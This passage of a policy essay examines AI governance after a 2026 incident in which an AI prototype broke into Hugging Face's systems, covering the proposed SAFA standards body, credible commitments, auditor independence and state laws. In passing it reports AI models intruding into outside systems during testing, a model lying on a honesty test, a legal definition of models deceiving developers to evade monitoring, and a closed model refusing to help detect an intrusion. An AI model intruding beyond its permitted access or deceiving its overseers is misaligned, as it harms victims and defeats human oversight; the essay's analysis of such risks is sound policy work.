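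Most of these companies also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers to run them on, so all three gain when more businesses run their own models. Hugging Face hosts open models. It also has direct evidence for its view, because it said it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model after a closed one refused to help. Closed models tend to refuse such requests because attackers could make the same ones.

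The argument for regulating open models is that nobody can recall them. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't trace every copy. Perrigo reports that open models are widely seen as three to six months behind the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei said he had never advocated a ban on open models and would not support one. He wanted government testing of every model above a certain level of capability, open or closed, before its release.

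Smaller labs have a separate complaint about who gets consulted. In August the White House agreed a voluntary testing arrangement with leading AI companies and decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the arrangement appears to leave out open-weight models. This could spare their developers a review of up to 30 days, but it could also hurt them if customers come to prefer closed models that the government has approved.

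The labs answer that safety duties should fall only on the few largest developers. Lehane would exempt startups, small developers and researchers working far from the frontier, and says that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". In 2025, OpenAI had already asked California to spare small developers, so it did not invent this position after the incident to deflect criticism. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds would also keep most of the cost away from small companies.

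Thresholds don't fully answer the objection. Khan compares the audits and tests to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it becomes a serious competitor. Whether these requirements are a barrier depends on where the threshold is and who pays for them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that has just reached the middle tier has spent about $333 million a year on development. A $20 million compliance bill would be 6% of that, compared with 0.6% for a developer just entering the top tier. A company that can afford to train frontier models could probably bear that burden.

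Open-weight developers face a different problem, which size limits can't solve. A closed lab can watch how people use its model, report incidents and switch the model off, but an open-weight developer can't do any of this for copies running on other people's computers. As Khan notes, an incident-reporting rule that relies on developers watching their models in use would in practice exempt open models. If lawmakers instead made such monitoring a condition of release, they would effectively ban open models at the frontier. Amodei's proposal to test models before release avoids this problem because the developer still has the only copy at that point.

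### How to tell capture from learning

A lab that has learned from a failure should support rules that bind it at least as tightly as its competitors. The labs' proposals appear to pass this test, because OpenAI and Anthropic are among the few companies large enough to face the strictest duties. But a rule requires little change from a company that already complies. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it said the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. OpenAI called for a duty to monitor after it had installed its new monitors. Both may be good rules, but a lab's support would be stronger evidence that it had learned from a failure if it did not yet meet the rule.

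A lab's support for penalties it would itself have incurred is harder to explain as self-interest. In July OpenAI would have broken a duty to monitor, but probably not the duty to notify victims. Lehane's September post doesn't propose a fine for breaking either duty. The June plan called for "enforceable consequences" but didn't specify an amount. Anthropic's call for fines tied to revenue is better evidence of sincerity, but it came before Anthropic had found its own break-ins, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic learned from them.

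A company trying to control its regulator would also want to stop the rules from becoming stricter. Anthropic's draft would have done this, which is the strongest evidence of self-serving rules in the 2026 record. OpenAI's plan leaves CAISI free to develop its standards but gives the labs a large role in designing the measurements. A lab could show good faith by supplying its data and letting the government choose the tests.

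Private lobbying is a better guide to a company's priorities than its public essays. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that overriding state laws should be "surgical". The draft Anthropic then gave to congressional offices went further than the FRONTIER Act in limiting what states could do, and it became public only because someone leaked it. Nothing similar has leaked from OpenAI, so OpenAI may look better than Anthropic partly because outsiders have seen less of its private lobbying. According to Semafor, frontier labs and advocacy groups have also been commenting on an unpublished Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Any lab could publish its comments so that outsiders could compare them with its speeches.

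Anthropic's revision of its draft will provide limited further evidence. The company promised changes only after safety advocates had attacked the leaked text, and a company interested mainly in its reputation would have promised the same. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic added something its critics had not demanded, such as a fine that it would have had to pay for its own break-ins.

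## Could a standards body founded by the labs be independent of them?

While Congress considered the FRONTIER Act, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. According to reports from September 2026, SAFA would have no such supervisor, and its founders had not explained how it would enforce its standards. It could still produce useful standards, but a lab could ignore any it disliked.

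### From Hassabis's essay to SAFA

The idea came before any of the summer's break-ins became public. Mark Thomas, a legal researcher, proposed a FINRA for AI in April, and Google adopted a version of it in June. The best-known version came from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he asked the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight. The industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

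At first, labs would submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the US. The labs would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret from the labs, so that developers could not tune their models to pass. Hassabis also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if necessary.

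The White House seemed interested. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei favoured a stronger regulator, a federal agency that could block model releases from the day it opened.

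OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was developing Hassabis's idea with Anthropic and Google, The Straits Times reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the labs were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The talks are on the record, but the group's name, SAFA, its planned functions and its lack of a government supervisor all come from unnamed sources.

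Those sources also explain why the labs gave up on federal oversight. Stan (2026) writes that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). 李 adds that the order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed the idea (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a longer summary of The Information's report for a Chinese financial site). The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

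If this account is right, the labs asked for a supervisor and didn't get one, so the lack of oversight is weak evidence that they wanted to avoid it. They could still write into SAFA's charter that it will accept a federal supervisor as soon as one exists.

SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, and the most detailed accounts of it still date from late September.

### What the labs have planned and what they have left open

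According to 李's summary, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also specify what the labs' existing voluntary promises require in practice and set qualifications for auditors.

Testing before release would not have covered the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The incident-reporting rules could help more if they apply to models still being tested.

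The founders had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. CAISI, the federal testing centre, already does some of this work, but some of SAFA's planners doubt that CAISI has the resources to do enough. The founders had not settled the membership rules either. SAFA would define which models count as frontier models, and the planners expected Meta and many open-source developers to fall outside the first round of assessments. Meta's absence would be awkward because one of its models also broke into an outside system during testing.

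The people under discussion also raise questions about independence. The three labs have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist and White House AI adviser, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both know the subject well, but METR might need SAFA's approval as an auditor, and Christiano's board seat formally ties him to one of the founders. The labs had not yet contacted some of the people on the list, so it shows only whom the founders were considering.

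### How FINRA works

FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a brokerage has to belong to FINRA to trade securities. FINRA inspects its members, investigates suspected violations, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. Because membership is compulsory, expulsion can put a firm out of business.

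The SEC supervises all of this and requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. Minor rule changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes need public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add or delete rules itself. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

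Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, recounts that a 1934 law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's power to a loaded shotgun kept "behind the door". Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the exchanges' rules. SAFA would start with less government backing than the exchanges had in 1934.

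| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerages | Three founders; terms for others undecided |
| Money | Industry fees, about $1.3 billion a year | Terms not public |
| Board | 12 public members and 10 from the industry | Make-up not public |
| Approval of rules | SEC | No government supervisor |
| Checks on members | Inspections and investigations | Sets standards; may or may not run tests |
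| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | SEC, then federal courts | Not set out |

The features that SAFA lacks, or has not settled, are mostly the ones that let FINRA act against a member's wishes.

### What critics say about FINRA

Even with these powers, FINRA has a mixed reputation. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over ordinary investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its penalties are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

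FINRA has also been slow to use its power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", which would warn investors about them. It labelled none in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG works for lawyers in securities disputes, so its clients may benefit from criticism of brokerages, but it based the count on public records.

An older scandal involved FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. In 1994, researchers showed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices that ended in an odd eighth of a dollar, which usually kept the gap between the buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares lost $250 to the gap instead of $125. The dealers' own association had not stopped a practice that made all of them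 richer. Thomas notes that the SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

Some lawyers make the opposite objection, that FINRA has too much power for a private body. Morgan's *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that people who enforce federal law must take office as the Constitution prescribes, and that FINRA's officials do not. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made this argument in court. Frazier cites a 2024 federal appeals court ruling that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case.

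SAFA avoids this problem for now because no law obliges a lab to obey it, but the problem will return if Congress makes SAFA's decisions binding. Frazier argues that a private regulator with real power needs close government supervision to be lawful, but that this supervision brings back the delays self-regulation was meant to avoid. He would leave research, testing and routine audits to several specialised private bodies, and let only federal agencies suspend a model or shut a lab out of the market.

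### Is a voluntary body better than none?

Supporters of a lab-funded body argue first that it could hire experts. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so a team of 100 would cost $100 million. The labs can afford that, but Congress rarely lets an agency pay such salaries. A private body could also move faster. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends such a body partly because frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking.

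The other argument is that nothing better was available. When the labs made their plan, the White House had no supervisor to offer and Congress was making little progress before the November elections. On this view, an imperfect body that starts work in early 2027 is better than a well-designed one that never exists. The argument will weaken if the Congress that takes office in January 2027 passes a law.

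Critics reply that voluntary rules fail when a company most wants to break them. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission and one of the best-known critics, wants labs to make decisions in the public interest (*Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*). In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects to the White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, because it lets them define their own oversight. The same objection applies to SAFA, whose founders would decide what it checks.

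Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* gives an economic reason for making standards enforceable. Without rules that bind everyone, some companies can profit by cutting corners while the public bears the harm. A lab that follows SAFA's standards could lose customers to one that never joined. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) add that many Americans do not trust AI, and think that only swift legislation can restore that trust.

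Kahn reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system, but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, with independent audits. A deadline would make that roadmap much more useful. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program ran for 16 years in the US before it required outside audits.

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian competitor, made a different complaint. He accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over who writes them. Thomas thinks there is little danger of shutting out newcomers, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars and compliance adds little to that. This addresses the worry about costs, but Cohere would still have no vote on the rules.

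Some people also doubt that the industry needs a new organisation. All three founders already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which also works on safety standards. According to 李's summary, a person who had been involved with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to respond to public concern. The Forum's membership is voluntary, and no government supervises it. If the same is true of SAFA, it will need to do something the Forum doesn't, such as testing models or publishing the results.

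### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Some of SAFA's planned work should carry little risk of breaking it. If three labs agree to report every break-in within three days, their customers lose nothing. But if they also agreed to release at most one new flagship model each per year, each could spend less on development without fearing that the others would take its customers, whether or not the limit made anyone safer.

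A good motive is not a reliable defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. A lab that joined a private agreement to slow down might have to make a similar argument in court.

Congress can remove the antitrust risk by passing a law. Thomas argues that FINRA can coordinate the conduct of rival brokerages without antitrust liability because its structure is written into federal law. A later article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), suggests a temporary alternative. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among AI developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The new body would then submit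 its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval.

Either route would involve the government again. The labs therefore have a selfish reason to want government supervision, since it would protect them from lawsuits and the public from a cartel. Without supervision, SAFA can probably work on tests, incident reports and auditors, but not safely on the limits to development that Hassabis and Amodei have in mind.

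### Who should write the standards for auditors?

SAFA's plan to set auditors' qualifications could matter more than its plan for testing, though it has attracted less attention. An audit firm that wanted work from the labs would need approval from a body the labs had founded. If the labs also chose and paid their auditors, they would influence every stage of auditing. In offshore drilling, the oil lobby's own safety centre similarly accredits the auditors.

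Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that people with no industry funding should define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The labs would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues compare labs that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

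The United States made a similar change in accounting after the fraud at Enron. Until then, the profession had largely written its own auditing standards for public companies. In 2002 Congress gave that work to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose five members the SEC appoints. Only two may be accountants. A board for AI auditors could likewise give a minority of seats to people with lab experience, to draw on their knowledge without giving them control.

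An independent standards body would have difficulty finding money and people. Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would provide the neutral funding. Congress could, but it could also withdraw it. Without experts, a board could write useless standards even if it were independent. But many of the best evaluators have worked at labs or expect to, so Nguyen and colleagues want stable careers in evaluation and rules on conflicts of interest.

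Nguyen and colleagues also propose that the new body certify a lab's processes and continuous monitoring, because a model can change soon after a test. This is sensible, but audits of management systems had no clear effect under Responsible Care. Auditors of AI labs should also test whether the process works, for example by setting off a realistic alert unannounced to see whether staff stop the run.

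### Money, appointments, vetoes and publication

With only a few members, SAFA would be much more exposed to pressure over money than FINRA. If members paid equal fees, each of FINRA's 3,000 members would provide about 0.03% of its budget, while each of SAFA's three founders would provide a third and could withdraw it by leaving. Thomas proposes a levy on the companies that supply computing power, within limits set by law, so that no lab controls the income. Until there is a law, the labs could commit the money several years in advance. Nguyen and colleagues want each lab's funding commitment tied to a commitment to give access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that the lab can't quietly withdraw the money or the access.

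A majority of independent directors helps only if they stay independent. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, so if one public member regularly sided with the industry, votes would tie, and if two did, the industry would have a majority. Thomas would require every new independent director to win majorities among both the industry directors and the existing independent ones. That would keep out people whom the labs don't respect, but it would also let the labs reject anyone they considered too strict. Someone other than the labs would need to choose the first independent directors, since no existing ones could balance the labs' votes.

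A supervisor should be able to overrule the body when it is too lenient. Under Thomas's plan, the government could ask the body for a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. The government would also decide which labs count as frontier developers, a decision that SAFA's founders intend to leave to SAFA. The NRC played this supervisory role for INPO. But Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a supervisor could also use its power for political ends. He would limit the subjects on which the supervisor could change rules, require it to give reasons, and let courts review its decisions.

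SAFA's founders could set its publication rules without waiting for Congress. Nguyen and colleagues propose public ratings for models, confidential findings for the lab concerned, and classified reports on details that could help an attacker. That would be more open than INPO, which keeps its grades secret. SAFA could also publish its draft standards, the labs' comments, and the name of any lab that refuses a test. Because SAFA can't fine or expel anyone, bad publicity may be its only penalty. Its charter would therefore have to let it publish without the lab's consent.

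## What makes a promise after an incident believable to outsiders?

Since SAFA would have no power to fine or expel a lab, outsiders would still have to decide for themselves whether to believe each lab's promises. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1960s. Broadly, they find that a promise is believable when a company would lose more by faking it than it would gain by being believed. That depends mostly on how likely the company is to get caught and what happens to it if it does.

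### Burnt bridges, degrees and hostages

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can strengthen their position by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to believe that it will fight. A lab that promises to stop a dangerous test still has the option of letting it run.

Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an action can reveal what kind of person takes it. In his model of the job market, employers can't tell which applicants are able, but able people find it easier to earn a degree. If the degree is hard enough, only they will bother to earn it. Because of this difference in difficulty, employers can treat the degree as evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

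Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied similar reasoning to companies that depend on each other. He compared what they put at risk to the hostages that rulers once exchanged to guarantee a treaty. He wrote that such commitments appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments. For example, a supplier that builds a factory useful to only one customer has a strong reason to keep that customer happy.

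*Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of the research, describes how hostages in this sense can bind the party that wants to be trusted, compensate the other party if things go wrong, and signal sincerity. A lab could do all of this by depositing money with a third party, which would pay it to the victims if the lab broke its promise. The lab would have to do this voluntarily, unlike nuclear utilities, which became hostages of each other without choosing to.

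### When an insincere lab will make the same promise

A hypothetical example shows when a promise separates sincere labs from insincere ones. Suppose being believed is worth $100 million to a lab because it keeps customers and avoids restrictions. If keeping the promise costs a sincere lab $60 million, it comes out $40 million ahead.

An insincere lab spends only $20 million, on announcements and a system that looks convincing, but it has a 10% chance of being caught and paying a $200 million penalty. Its expected cost is 20 + 0.1 × 200 = $40 million, which leaves an expected gain of $60 million, more than the sincere lab gains. Both kinds of lab make the promise, so outsiders learn nothing from hearing it, as in the earlier Bayesian example.

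If the chance of getting caught is 50%, the insincere lab expects to pay $120 million and would lose $20 million by making the promise. Only sincere labs make it, so outsiders can believe them. This holds whenever the chance is above 40%, the point at which the expected cost of faking equals the $100 million benefit. In general, a promise separates sincere labs from insincere ones when C < B < F + pD, where B is the benefit of being believed, C the cost of keeping the promise, F the cost of faking it, p the chance of getting caught and D the penalty.

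An insincere lab's decision to make the same promise depends on its chance of being caught and the penalty it would face, not on the sincere lab's $60 million. A lab can therefore spend heavily on safety and still give outsiders no reason to believe it, if another lab could falsely claim to have spent the same.

Raising the penalty instead of catching more insincere labs can backfire when inspectors make mistakes. Suppose the chance of catching an insincere lab stays at 10% and the penalty rises to $1 billion. The insincere lab now expects to pay $120 million and gives up. But if inspectors also wrongly penalise 5% of sincere labs, a sincere lab expects to lose $50 million on top of its $60 million cost, so it gives up too. With the original penalty and a 50% chance of catching insincere labs, the same error rate would cost a sincere lab only $10 million.

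After an incident, an insincere lab has more reason to copy a sincere lab's promise because it gains more from being believed. If angry customers and a hostile Congress raise that gain to $150 million, the insincere lab will keep copying the promise unless the chance of getting caught is at least 65%. A promise that was believable before an incident may therefore need more checking after it.

### Six tests for a promise

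The example suggests six tests that an outsider can apply.

| Test | What it changes in the example |
|---|---|
| The claim is specific and outsiders can check it | Raises the chance of catching a breach |
| The lab published its criteria before the decision they govern | Stops the lab from redefining a breach afterwards |
| The promise has a real cost that an insincere lab can't avoid | Raises the $20 million cost of faking |
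| Someone the lab does not choose or pay verifies it | Raises the chance of catching a breach |
| Breaking it brings a penalty | Sets the $200 million |
| The lab can't quietly reverse it | Stops the lab from being believed and then dropping the promise |

Disputes over the labs' safety frameworks in the year before the Hugging Face incident show why most of these tests matter. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of these disputes. She writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, and the companies contest some of her conclusions.

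Nobody can catch a lab breaking a promise if the lab can decide, after releasing a model, what the promise meant. A dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework illustrates this problem, whichever side was right. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for hacking ability. The framework seemed to require safeguards against misalignment for a model with that rating. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also act by themselves over long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators thought the wording was clear.

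A promise is more believable if the lab states in advance both an exact limit and which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Outsiders could see the conflict because xAI had published the number in advance. But xAI hadn't said beforehand that coding models were exempt, so its promise was only partly defined when it was made.

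Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed it to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, even if its competitors carried on. Anthropic could have lost a great deal by keeping this promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said the commitment created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. The more a lab would lose by keeping a promise, the more reason it has to decide that the promise doesn't yet apply, so someone outside the lab needs to make that judgement.

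No outside party judged whether Google followed its own framework when it upgraded Gemini's Deep Think mode that February. Google had promised in the framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports that a Google spokesperson first said the existing evaluations applied, then said the company had run additional ones, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. That may well be true, but outsiders had no evidence beyond Google's statements.

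The penalty for breaking a promise can be something other than a fine. Cruise lost far more from the suspension of its permit than from its fines. But Responsible Care's threat of expulsion had little force because the chemical association never carried it out.

Reversing a promise can be much easier for a lab than for an aircraft manufacturer. Boeing had to persuade Congress to lift a deadline, which left a public record. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause by publishing a new version of its own policy. It did so openly, and its chief scientist said it couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Labs need to be able to replace rules that no longer work, but outsiders can judge the changes better if they see the new rule and the reason for it before the lab relies on it.

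### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from India. Starting in 1996, the state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The state recertified auditors every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could remove those who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the pollution readings.

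Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system in a two-year experiment covering 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). About half the plants kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were closer to the colleges'.

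Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, often placing them just below it. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't simply come from hiring more honest firms.

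Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the final audits. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also affect the 0.21 estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

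Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that this change helped on its own. The other changes probably depend on each other. For instance, a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody would repeat the readings.

An AI version could have the labs pay into a common fund, an outside body assign the evaluators, and a second team repeat some of the tests without warning. It would be harder to run than the system in Gujarat, where dozens of firms were certified to audit plants and used standard methods to measure pollution. Far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they have no standard measure of whether one is safe.

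### Which companies keep voluntary promises?

Auditors are especially important for companies with poor records. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants that had committed to police their own compliance with environmental law. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and significantly less likely to follow through if they had a history of breaking the rules.

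An earlier paper by the same researchers, summarised in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), examined the results of a self-policing programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. On average, plants that joined had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The researchers found strong evidence of this improvement at plants with clean records but none at plants with worse ones.

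These findings suggest that self-regulation works least well for the companies that most need to improve. A single incident doesn't give a lab a record like these plants had, particularly if careful labs have incidents too. A second similar incident would bring the lab closer to such a record, and outsiders should then want more than another promise.

Short and Toffel also found that plants followed through more often when they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment, which complicates the case for penalties. A company that promises reform to escape a particular punishment may lose interest once the threat has passed. Regular inspections and known penalties for every company should cause less of this problem than a sudden threat against one. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

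### California makes labs follow their own frameworks

State legislators have given labs' voluntary promises some legal force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. A lab that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the lab is following its framework, unless the lab made them reasonably and in good faith.

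California law lets a lab decide most of what it promises. The lab's framework must explain how it decides which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it manages models used inside the company, but the law doesn't set any of the thresholds. It requires the lab to describe its approach to using outside evaluators without requiring it to use any. An analysis by the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach". The law is much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

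A lab can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This prevents a lab from keeping a reversal secret permanently, but the law appears to let it weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker rule and explain the change up to a month later. Requiring publication before the change takes effect would close this gap.

The reporting rules in California's SB 53 might not have covered the Hugging Face incident. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. A lab could dispute whether an incident met those conditions. When a lab reports an incident, the public can't obtain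 the report under the state's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents.

Making a framework binding also gives a lab a reason to promise less in it. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, rather than using its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new framework defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed promises stayed in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, where breaking them would not violate the law.

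Gallagher also reports that the policy writer Dean Ball defends flexible rules on the grounds that AI changes too quickly for legislators to specify the best standards. That is a good reason not to fix technical thresholds in a statute, but it doesn't follow that each lab should set its own. An outside body could set minimum thresholds and revise them, much as an independent board writes the accounting rules that American companies must follow.

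### New York and Illinois add deadlines, rules and audits

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules. Those rules could strengthen the law without another vote in the legislature.

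According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment cut the act's maximum fines by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendment also changed the definition of a large developer to match California's.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the main difference is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't become compulsory until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

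According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor decides whether the lab has substantially complied with the law, assesses its internal controls and identifies any material departures. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. A lab therefore can't keep a bad audit secret, although outsiders may not see all of it.

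| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
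| Left to the lab | Thresholds, safeguards and whether to use outside evaluators | Much of the framework's content | Much of the framework's content and the choice of auditor |

Illinois bars auditors with certain conflicts of interest, but the lab still hires the auditor. Gujarat also had rules meant to keep auditors honest, but its auditors reported false figures while the plants they audited chose and paid them. AI auditors may behave better, since a large firm has a valuable reputation to protect. But a lab that dislikes one year's report could look for a more lenient auditor the next year. Illinois could reduce that risk by assigning auditors itself and charging labs for the audits. It already makes large developers pay towards running the regulatory system.

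Other states are starting to regulate the auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, two California measures that Lehane had endorsed, SB 813 and AB 1405, will lead to standards for AI auditors and ban unregistered ones. Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend a licensing system. The Coalition advised legislators on these subjects, so it has a stake in the outcome. Registration would let a state exclude dishonest auditors, but labs could still choose which registered auditor to use.

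An honest auditor can't make a weak promise stronger. Gallagher points out that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework because the framework requires so little. An Illinois auditor may likewise be able to confirm that a lab followed its framework, but not that the framework was good enough.

### Are the penalties large enough?

The fines are small compared with the labs' revenue. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. A lab could commit several violations at once, but it would take a great many for the total to matter.

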